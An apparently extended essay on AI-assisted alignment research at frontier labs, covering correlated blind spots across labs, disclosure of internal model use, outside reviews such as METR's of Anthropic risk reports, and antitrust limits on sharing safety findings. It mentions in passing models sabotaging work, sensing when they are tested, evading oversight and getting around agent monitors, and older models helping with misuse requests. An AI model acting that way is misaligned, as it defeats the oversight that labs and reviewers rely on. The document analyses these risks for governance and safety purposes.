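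Alignment research meets some of these conditions, since there are only a handful of frontier labs and evidence on fuzzy questions is often weak. On crisp tasks, though, agents can easily run many experiments, so the labs would probably lose time and gain little by keeping results from each other. Rosenstock and colleagues caution that the models are too simple for us to know which real communities they describe.

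They are more confident that a group needs some diversity before it settles on an answer, because this held in every model they discuss. They also cite work in which more communication helps when some participants try to push the others towards a particular conclusion. This could easily apply to labs, which have commercial reasons to prefer some safety findings over others. These models support labs trying different things much more strongly than they support labs hiding what they find.

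### Would a varied team beat a team of the best?

Labs could lose variety if they all use whichever assistant performs best. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argue that a team of the best performers can do worse than a randomly chosen team.

In their simulation, 2,000 points form a ring, each with a value, and the aim is to find the highest value. A problem solver is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. This solver checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries its other steps in turn, and stops when none of them leads to a higher value. There are 6,840 possible solvers. Ten solvers picked at random did better working together than the ten that scored highest on their own.

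Hong and Page's explanation is that the best solvers tend to be similar. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* makes the related point that members of a diverse group are less likely to get stuck at the same time or in the same place, so another can often continue when one gets stuck.

The mathematician Thompson reproduced the result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) but disputes this explanation. Hong and Page had measured diversity by counting the positions at which solvers' lists differed. Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity on this measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Thompson thinks the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

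Hong and Page also published a theorem, which Thompson considers trivial once its errors are fixed. The theorem assumes that the best solver sometimes fails, that extra copies of the best solver add nothing, and that all the solvers together always succeed. A big enough random team will almost certainly include at least one copy of every solver, so it will beat a team of only copies of the best one.

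Part of Thompson's objection is that ten copies of an algorithm would all paint the same wall of a house, but ten people probably wouldn't. This is a good objection to using the theorem for hiring, but it is weaker for AI research assistants, since copies of one model are a lot alike. They still differ somewhat, because their outputs vary at random and each copy may read different documents.

Even so, the theorem doesn't show how much variety a real research team needs. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated Hong and Page's work, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

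How diversity is arranged may matter as much as how much of it there is. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports simulations in which agents with different abilities did best when they were mixed together. But agents with different knowledge did best in the long run when those with similar knowledge were close to each other, because this preserved more variety across the whole network.

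Labs that train assistants on their own files would have roughly this second arrangement, with similar knowledge within each lab and different knowledge between labs. The comparison is loose because the simulated agents were all connected through one network, and labs share much less.

### What a team of identical agents found

Anthropic's experiment on training a strong model with a weaker one tests more directly whether variety helps AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent had a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight given to each training example. The other team had no assigned directions.

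The team with assigned directions scored 0.97, as described earlier, and the human researchers scored 0.23. The other team still scored almost three times as high as the humans, according to Anthropic's summary.

Wen and colleagues measured the variety of ideas by having Claude sort them into 11 families and then calculating the Shannon entropy, which is higher when the ideas are more evenly spread. The entropy would be 0 bits if all nine agents were working on the same family, and about 3.2 bits if each were working on a different one. It collapsed quickly in the team without directions, whose agents concentrated on a few families such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Assigning directions largely prevented this collapse.

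In preliminary runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for the agents in advance. The agents did much worse with these ideas than with only a vague direction. Many of the ideas were alike, and others sounded good but didn't work.

Every agent in this study had the same weights, so the variety came from their instructions. The agents also shared their findings and code throughout. A lab can therefore get at least some of the benefits of a broad search from a single model, even if its rivals' assistants have similar priors.

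Different instructions probably do less to correct shared blind spots. They change where an agent looks, but an agent told to focus on the training data has no particular reason to question the test that scores its work. This blind spot mattered less here because a separate server scored the agents' predictions against known answers. In alignment research without known answers, nine agents with different instructions could all trust the same faulty honesty test.

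The comparison also used only one team of nine in each condition, so luck could explain some of the difference. A later study's results were less favourable to variety.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the full results of the August study in which agents tried to fix ten known failures. As before, agents tended to settle on one approach, apparently following the dominant published research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

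This narrowing did no obvious harm. Giving five agents five different ideas from human researchers didn't improve their results. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the winning methods scored about as well as before or better on the original benchmarks. In open-ended tests of behaviour, though, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

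Sharing results seemed to help, though Chen and colleagues compared only one run that had a forum where agents read each other's results with one run that did not. The best method closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy with the forum and 17.1% without it. Zollman's model would suggest the opposite, but the result fits Rosenstock and colleagues' finding that sharing does little harm when experiments are informative.

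The two studies may differ because researchers had already published good methods for problems like sycophancy. If so, agents could start from those methods and gained less from exploring widely. Variety should matter more for problems that nobody knows how to solve, though neither study tested this directly.

### Four labs and one flaw

Labs also need to notice when a promising method doesn't work. Suppose four labs are considering the same alignment method, which has a serious flaw. Each lab has a 30% chance of missing the flaw, and a lab that misses it deploys the method.

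If the four labs' assistants have identical priors and make identical mistakes, either all four miss the flaw or none do. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 76%.

With pooling, meaning that labs share what they find and act on each other's warnings, one lab's discovery protects all of them.

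| | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| With pooling, chance that any lab deploys the flaw | 0.8% | 30% |
| Without pooling, chance that any lab deploys the flaw | 76% | 30% |
| Without pooling, average number of labs that deploy it | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Pooling helps labs that make independent mistakes a lot, but it doesn't help labs that make identical mistakes, because none of them ever knows something the others don't. Without pooling, diversity makes it more likely that at least one lab deploys the flaw, even though the average number of flawed deployments stays at 1.2. Labs with identical mistakes usually have no flawed deployments and sometimes have four, while labs with independent mistakes often have one or two.

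Pooling warnings may not be enough if it works only some of the time. Suppose that in some cases warnings reach and convince every lab, and in the rest no lab shares anything. Pooling would then have to work about 61% of the time for independent mistakes to make a flawed deployment less likely than identical mistakes would.

Labs' assistants will probably fall between these extremes, since their models already share many mistakes. Suppose the four labs make the same judgment in 30% of cases and decide independently in the rest, which gives their mistakes a correlation of 0.3. The chance that at least one lab misses the flaw is then 62%, and the chance that all four miss it is 9.6%, compared with 0.8% if they were fully independent. Even this modest overlap makes pooling much less effective.

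The example also assumes each lab has a 30% chance of missing the flaw, but a lab's private files could change that chance. An old note that a test is reliable would raise it, and a record of how the test once failed would lower it. If one lab's checks missed only 10% of flaws, all four labs could adopt them. The chance of any flawed deployment without pooling would then be 10% rather than 76%.

### Does safety depend on the best lab or the weakest?

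When labs are searching for a good method, one success can be enough, because a lab that publishes its method can help everyone. If four labs each have a 20% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59% if their efforts are independent and 20% if they all do the same thing.

For safety failures, the field may do only as well as its weakest lab. If one lab releases a dangerous model, the people harmed may not be its customers, and another lab's good method won't protect them unless the first lab uses it. Without sharing, the chance that all four labs find a good method is 0.2% if they search independently, compared with 20% if they do the same thing and succeed or fail together.

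It therefore matters how many labs have to fail before something goes badly wrong. These are the chances without pooling, again assuming each lab misses 30% of flaws.

| Number of labs that must deploy the flaw to cause serious harm | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 76% | 30% |
| At least two | 35% | 30% |
| At least three | 8% | 30% |
| All four | 0.8% | 30% |

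If a single flawed model can cause a catastrophe, identical labs are safer. If other labs' models could help detect or contain the flawed one, diversity looks much better, because at least one model will nearly always be sound. If harm increases with the number of flawed deployments, diversity makes no difference without pooling, but helps with any amount of it.

It's unclear which of these applies. Flaws in today's models usually do limited damage, and other labs can learn from them once they become public, which favours diversity. But a much more capable model could do irreversible harm before anyone has time to respond, in which case the first row of the table would matter most.

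### What labs lose by diverging

Labs with different assistants may repeat each other's failed experiments. Researchers mostly publish what worked, as Wen and colleagues point out, so a lab may not know that a rival has already tried a method and failed. If four labs each spend two weeks on a method that doesn't work, the field spends eight weeks learning what one lab could have learned in two. Research agents record every failed attempt by default, so labs could share their failures more easily if they wanted to.

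Some repetition is useful, though. If an experiment has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a method that works, the chance that four independent attempts all reject it is only 0.8%. Labs with the same prior might not try again after the first failure.

Labs might also stop measuring the same thing. In the earlier honesty test, the vaguer model's score rose from 70% to 80% because the lab counted unclear answers as honest. A lab that counted only clear, honest answers would have reported a fall from 60% to 40%.

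If the labs published only their scores, they would seem to disagree about whether the method works, even though they had seen the same answers. But if they shared the answers too, the disagreement would expose the flaw in the first lab's test. Two labs with the same scoring rule would have agreed and missed the flaw.

A good method might also work only where it was found, which would weaken the argument that one lab's success can help everyone. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where its score was about twice the human baseline. Anthropic reports that their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at judging code.

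In the production trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was only 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out the model's own judgements well enough, and they tested only one simple way of doing so.

Chen and colleagues had more success. Their agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those used to develop them. But those were open models, and moving a method between two frontier labs could be harder if each has its own training system, data and tests.

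Different priors can make it harder for labs to learn from each other, even when they share everything. The optimistic assistant from earlier started at 80% and reached 94% after one good result. If a rival lab then shares an equally strong bad result, the assistant falls back to 80%, and its lab may carry on as planned. The sceptical assistant at the other lab would go from 50% to 20% on the same evidence.

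### How strong is each side's case?

The best argument for different priors is that a field can't correct an assumption that nobody questions. Alignment has few labs and weak evidence, and no one knows which methods will work on much more capable models. If every lab's assistant relies on the same faulty test, more research with them may only make everyone more confident in it. A lab with different assumptions might find the flaw. Even if it doesn't warn the others, it may avoid relying on the test when it deploys its own models.

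On the other hand, labs can get a lot of the variety their search needs by giving copies of one model different instructions. Different priors mainly add a chance for labs to catch each other's mistakes, and most of that benefit depends on labs sharing their warnings and believing each other's. If they don't, diversity mostly gives the field more ways to fail. When one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, it would be safer for every lab to use the best available checks, even if they all had the same blind spots as a result.

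I expect diversity in labs' priors to be more useful now than later, unless labs get much better at sharing. Today a flawed release is usually recoverable, and researchers still need to find out which methods work. As models become more capable, a mistake by one lab does more harm.

Labs could also differ in some ways and not others, for example by exploring different methods but agreeing on some of the checks a model must pass before release. The next table extends the four-lab example to compare several ways of doing this without pooling. It assumes that every check misses 30% of flaws and that the mistakes of different checks are independent.

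| Checks before release | Any lab deploys the flaw | All four deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| One check that all labs share | 30% | 30% |
| One check of each lab's own | 76% | 0.8% |
| One shared check and one of each lab's own | 23% | 0.2% |
| Two shared checks | 9% | 9% |

Adding each lab's own check to a shared one lowers both the risk of a single failure and the risk that every lab fails at once. Two shared checks lower the first risk more, but they leave a 9% chance that every lab fails at once.

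## What can outsiders see of a lab's internal assumptions?

A second check lowers the risk of a flawed release only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Someone outside the lab could do this check well because they haven't absorbed the lab's design documents, but they need to see enough of the lab's work to question it.

In most sciences, reviewers read a paper before publication and other teams can later repeat the experiment. Several of the experiments on models' beliefs described earlier used open models like Llama 3.1 8B, so another team can download the same model and rerun the experiment.

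A research assistant trained on private files is much harder for outsiders to check. The lab may never release it, as with Google's customised model, because it could reveal trade secrets. Outsiders also can't read the training files, and the assistant's results may rest on internal work that only the lab can look up.

Suppose the lab with the flawed honesty test publishes a paper about its new training method. The paper reports a higher honesty score and says that staff had validated the test in earlier internal work. A peer reviewer can ask for more detail, but can't read the old design document behind that claim. Another team could write its own honesty test and get a different result, but it wouldn't know whether the test or the model was the cause.

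Open research often lacks transparency too. In Navaie's pilot study, only one of ten alignment papers met the standard for transparency and disclosure, although nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty. But when the model and data are public, someone who becomes suspicious can still run the check years later.

### What labs publish now

Labs disclose some of their internal AI use in risk reports and in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues collect several examples. Anthropic has said its staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of the model's development, after a 24-hour period of alignment testing. OpenAI has said its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Outsiders can see from these statements what staff used a model for, but not which internal documents it learned from.

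OpenAI's research-acceleration data covers more of the research process. The company sorts its agents' work into six stages, from choosing research directions to communicating findings, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI published its first figures in September partly to encourage other labs to do the same.

In November, OpenAI added a survey asking researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. OpenAI lists data as another input to AI research, but the update focuses on agents. Readers can learn how much OpenAI's researchers depend on their agents, but little about what those agents have picked up from OpenAI.

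Labs also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage serious risks. In these and other public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a lot of detail about monitoring and code review, but very little about who writes the rules these systems enforce.

A lab may keep a list of commands that agents can run without asking a person, yet not name anyone responsible for the list in its public documents. The lab may well have someone in that role, but if staff came to tolerate more risk and kept adding riskier commands, an outsider would have no way to notice.

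### What the law requires

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Kwon and Casper, examines how laws and proposals treated internal deployment as of January 2026. The EU AI Act exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market, but it counts a company's "own use" of a system as putting it into service. A research assistant could arguably be either exempt or covered.

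California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to review their safeguards before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also uses the word without defining it.

| Law | What large developers must report about internal use | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A high-level safety framework, with detailed model reports only for models they put on the market | Regulators can request more documents |
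| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Nobody independent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and developers must register | Nobody independent |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Confidential risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | An independent auditor checks compliance each year from 2028 |

No report in the table has to list the internal files a model was trained on. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would come closer by letting regulators request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper point out that regulators would first need to know which company to ask, and that the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment wouldn't apply to models that never leave the company.

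Labs can also change internal models after assessing them. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model and then trains it on the company's own codebase, which makes the model much better at navigating the company's systems. Under both the EU and US rules, the company largely decides whether such a change is big enough to report.

Changes in a model's research prior would be even easier to leave out. The EU code mostly ties new assessments to changes in a model's capabilities, computing power or access to tools. Training on a lab's old discussions could make an assistant more pessimistic about interpretability without making it more capable or giving it new tools, so the lab could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

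The Illinois audit has no equivalent in California or New York law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, as well as any other material reasonably needed for the audit. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

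OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois AI accountability bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make very subjective judgements without national standards, according to Schweikert (2026) in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits.

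The law requires the auditor to check whether the developer has complied with it, which is easier than checking whether the developer's safety claims are true. An auditor could confirm that a lab followed its framework and ran its honesty test on schedule without asking whether the test measures honesty. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A lab with a blind spot believes what it tells people, so the ban might not apply.

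### Would a longer list of disclosures help?

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally. The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and developers would update their answers every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Some of the answers would help an outsider worried about inherited assumptions.

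| Question on the list | What the answer could show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the internal model a fine-tuned version of a public one? | Whether the assistant has had extra training | Which files it trained on |
| Which tasks does it do? | Whether it works on evaluations or training data | What it expects to find |
| What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | How often a person has a chance to catch a mistake | Whether that person shares the assumption |
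| How does it score on misalignment tests? | Whether it passes those tests | Whether the tests measure the right thing |

Charnock and colleagues also prioritise four questions because the answers would be useful and fairly easy to give. Only one of the four, the question about human review, is in the table. The other three are which worrying behaviours the lab monitors, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, and what safety measures it has in place.

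The list would be much more useful for this purpose if it included questions about which kinds of internal documents a lab's assistant trained on, whether they included discussions about safety, and roughly how much of the material was AI-written. It could also include a question about which of the lab's safety claims depend on a test that only its own staff have validated.

Even complete answers wouldn't reveal an assumption that nobody at the lab has noticed. The earlier experiments also suggest that interviewing the assistant wouldn't be enough, since models can act on claims they reject when asked directly. A reviewer would probably learn more by giving the assistant realistic research tasks, with prompts that look like the lab's internal ones and so bring out what it learned from the lab's files. To do this, the reviewer would need access to the model as well as a report about it.

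### What outside reviewers have caught

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In one, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

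The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that someone who chose this answer could have meant anything from 0% to almost 50%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

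The wording may also have influenced the answers. The question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so employees could tell which answer Anthropic expected. Anthropic contacted the five who gave a different answer to clarify what they meant, but did not contact the 11 whose answers suggested a lower risk.

Anthropic then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. But METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, which readers of the public report couldn't have known.

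METR also questioned an assumption behind Anthropic's whole argument, that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate AI research. It replied that AI progress could speed up dramatically even if people still chose the research directions, as long as AI did the engineering, experiments and analysis.

Despite these objections, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. But it said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 helped persuade it, as did the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any key area of research during months of public use. An assistant used only inside the lab wouldn't provide that second kind of evidence.

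METR (2026) had a similar result when it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. It found some minor misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be others. It also worried that the model could tell when it was being tested, which would make the assessment less reliable. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though its confidence came partly from the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident.

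In both cases METR expected Anthropic to revise its report, so the reviews seem to have improved the evidence without changing the conclusions. Outsiders have had a more direct effect on safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. UK and US government testers also found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers (models that detect dangerous requests or answers), which helped the companies strengthen them.

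This difference makes sense because testing can show whether an attack on a monitor works, but experts can reasonably disagree about how much a survey of 16 people proves. Inherited assumptions about alignment will mostly be open to the same kind of disagreement, so outside reviewers may find it hard to change a lab's mind about them.

### Why labs keep their files private

Labs have some good reasons for secrecy. If a lab published the details of its monitoring system, attackers or a misaligned model could use them to get around it. Details about workflows and computing power could help competitors, or push them to speed up their own automated research.

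In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney argue that internal models are attractive to thieves because they will be the first to develop dangerous skills in areas like cyberattacks and bioweapon design. They want more outside oversight of these models, but also better protection from rivals, hackers and hostile governments.

A private corpus could contain unfixed security flaws, plans for future models and employees' private messages, so it would be unreasonable to expect a lab to publish it. But these are much weaker reasons not to describe the corpus in general terms, as Google has already done for its customised coding model.

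Some secrecy also protects a lab's reputation. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a lab may not want to reveal weak safeguards or poor internal processes. They warn that a duty to publish could discourage a lab from examining itself closely, since it might have to disclose what it found.

### Summaries for the public, records for an auditor

A common proposal is two tiers of disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and an auditor or regulator gets the full records in confidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend this for internal models, and Stix and colleagues want labs to share critical information with selected staff and government agencies. Navaie proposes four tiers.

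Regulators in other industries already have access to companies' internal information. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear regulators have on-site inspectors who can see monitoring data as it comes in, and that drug companies must give regulators detailed trial plans before testing begins.

Anthropic tried a voluntary version in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) appeared with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what Anthropic was leaving out.

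METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended this approach to four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public one. It was assessing the risk that agents would start running without permission, but a reviewer with this kind of access could also test for inherited assumptions.

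The companies still had a lot of control. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot to its conclusions. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it needs to stay on good terms with the companies. But no company could block the public report, whereas Anthropic had been able to veto METR's review of its survey.

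The Illinois law will make it harder for a lab to withdraw. Within 30 days of receiving an auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report, and must explain its redactions as far as it safely can. The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they could make it hard to trace one assumption through thousands of files.

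Access to the full records could also make an auditor less independent. An auditor who starts with the lab's design documents may see the honesty test as the lab sees it, much as reviewers tend to accept an agent's explanation of its own code. Suppose the lab's checks miss 30% of flaws and an auditor also misses 30%. If the two work independently, together they would miss 9%. If the auditor accepts the lab's reasoning half the time, they would miss 19.5%.

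One auditor may also review several labs, as METR did, so a single mistake could affect all of them. This makes the public summary more important, because many more people can check it. In the honesty test example, the lab could say in one sentence that it counts unclear answers as honest. That would reveal no trade secrets, and an outside reader might spot the flaw.

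## What may rival labs tell each other about safety?

Researchers at other labs are probably the outsiders most likely to spot a flaw in one lab's honesty test, because they design similar tests themselves. However, they work for its competitors, and antitrust law limits what competitors can arrange with each other. US law probably lets labs share most of what they know about safety, but deciding together what to do about it is legally much riskier.

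### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Almost every business deal restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal regardless of any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

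*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) concerned plasterboard makers who phoned each other to check the prices they were offering particular customers. The Supreme Court held that exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, because it can make a market more competitive. Whether an exchange is legal depends largely on the industry's structure and what the companies tell each other. The Court added that exchanges of current prices are the most likely to do harm.

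Any exchange between frontier labs looks more suspicious because there are only a few of them, and a lot therefore depends on what they share. The ratings below are rough, and a court would look at the details of each case.

| What the labs do | Likely antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share a jailbreak that works on several models | Low | It's technical and doesn't reveal anyone's business plans |
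| Share safety test results for released models | Low | Each lab still decides how to respond |
| Share test results and launch dates for unreleased models | Higher | Rivals could adjust their own launches |
| Share prices, costs or planned output | High | Rivals could use them to avoid competing |
| Agree not to release models until a certain date | High | The agreement limits what customers can buy |

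Suppose Lab A tells Lab B that a common monitoring method misses a certain kind of sabotage. Lab B checks, finds the same problem, and delays its next model by a month. That is probably lawful, because Lab B made the decision alone. If the labs instead agree to each wait a month, neither has to worry about losing customers to the other. A court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, even if both labs were sincerely concerned about safety.

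Safety isn't a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because defendants can't argue under the rule of reason that competition itself is harmful. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent the authorities from weighing AI safety against harm to competition.

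Courts and regulators have some reason to be wary of rivals cooperating on safety. In 1969, US carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused them of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing the controls.

### Where US law stood in late 2026

For over two decades, companies could consult official guidelines on how the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judged collaborations between competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They cautioned that the withdrawal didn't change how they would assess collaborations, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), but it left lawyers with less guidance to rely on.

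The old guidelines included a safety zone for collaborations whose members held no more than 20% of any affected market, as Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would presumably exceed 20%, so it might not have covered them anyway.

In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and security. The agencies don't appear to have published new guidance by mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported its panel's views on agreements to slow the release of AI. Most of the antitrust experts on the panel opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance.

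A lab can ask antitrust regulators about a specific plan to share safety information with rivals. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. Both often take months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, and neither prevents private companies or states from suing. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses.

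The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces this risk for formal joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. If the members notify both agencies within 90 days of signing an agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. But the Act doesn't help much when a researcher wants to warn someone at another lab right away.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for doing more. In 2014 the agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law, and in 2015 Congress wrote a similar protection into law. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has alluded to the 2014 statement and offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. An executive order in June 2026 also called for a voluntary AI cybersecurity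 clearinghouse (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), though it's unclear whether this would cover alignment research.

### A proposed exemption

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in July 2026. The bill would let companies share information and help each other with certain AI security risks, including AI that helps people build weapons or evades human oversight. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first told the Justice Department which risk concerned them and what they planned to restrict.

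A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. Exchanging prices or costs would remain illegal. The attorney general could still ask a court to block an arrangement likely to increase the risks overall.

The bill would probably cover a warning about a flaw in an honesty test if the flaw could hide a model's attempts to evade oversight. It's less likely to cover a warning about a flaw that only affects how much a chatbot flatters its users.

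One condition would require a company that receives information to have reasonable controls on its use for other purposes. This would be awkward for labs that train on their own files, because an assistant trained on a rival's warning could apply it to ordinary product work. The lab could keep the warning out of the training data and let only its safety agents retrieve it, but then its other assistants might repeat the mistake.

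Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In late November lawmakers still hoped to pass the bill by the end of 2026, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. It's unclear whether the final version will include the exemption.

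### What EU law adds

A US exemption wouldn't protect labs from EU law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. An agreement can still be allowed if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and doesn't eliminate it.

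According to the European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, even a one-way disclosure can break EU competition rules if a competitor accepts commercially sensitive information, such as plans for future prices. The guidelines suggest safeguards such as aggregating the data or using a "clean team", a small group whose members don't make commercial decisions.

In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission didn't object to some of the companies' other technical cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid. By analogy, labs could probably develop a shared safety test, but they shouldn't agree to do no more than pass it.

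### What labs already share

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement on sharing three kinds of information, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as attackers and their methods; and
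- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, according to its *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop test data for prompts that could have harmless or dangerous uses. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum in April to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to distil their models.

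These categories don't clearly cover the mistakes labs' assistants might inherit. A jailbreak is a vulnerability, but a failed training method or a badly designed honesty test may not be. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so it's hard to know how broadly members interpret it. SpaceXAI and smaller developers aren't members, though the Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

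### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned from testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. They used the public developer interfaces, so neither had to hand over model weights or internal documents. Each lab relaxed some of the filters around its own models for the tests, and they exchanged results before publishing them on August 27.

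*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A Claude-based agent held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another Claude model scored their behaviour. OpenAI (2025) tested how well models followed instructions, resisted jailbreaks, answered factual questions and avoided scheming.

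| Test | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with misuse | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with requests about drugs, bombs and attacks, but o3 was cautious | Opus 4 resisted more than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3 |
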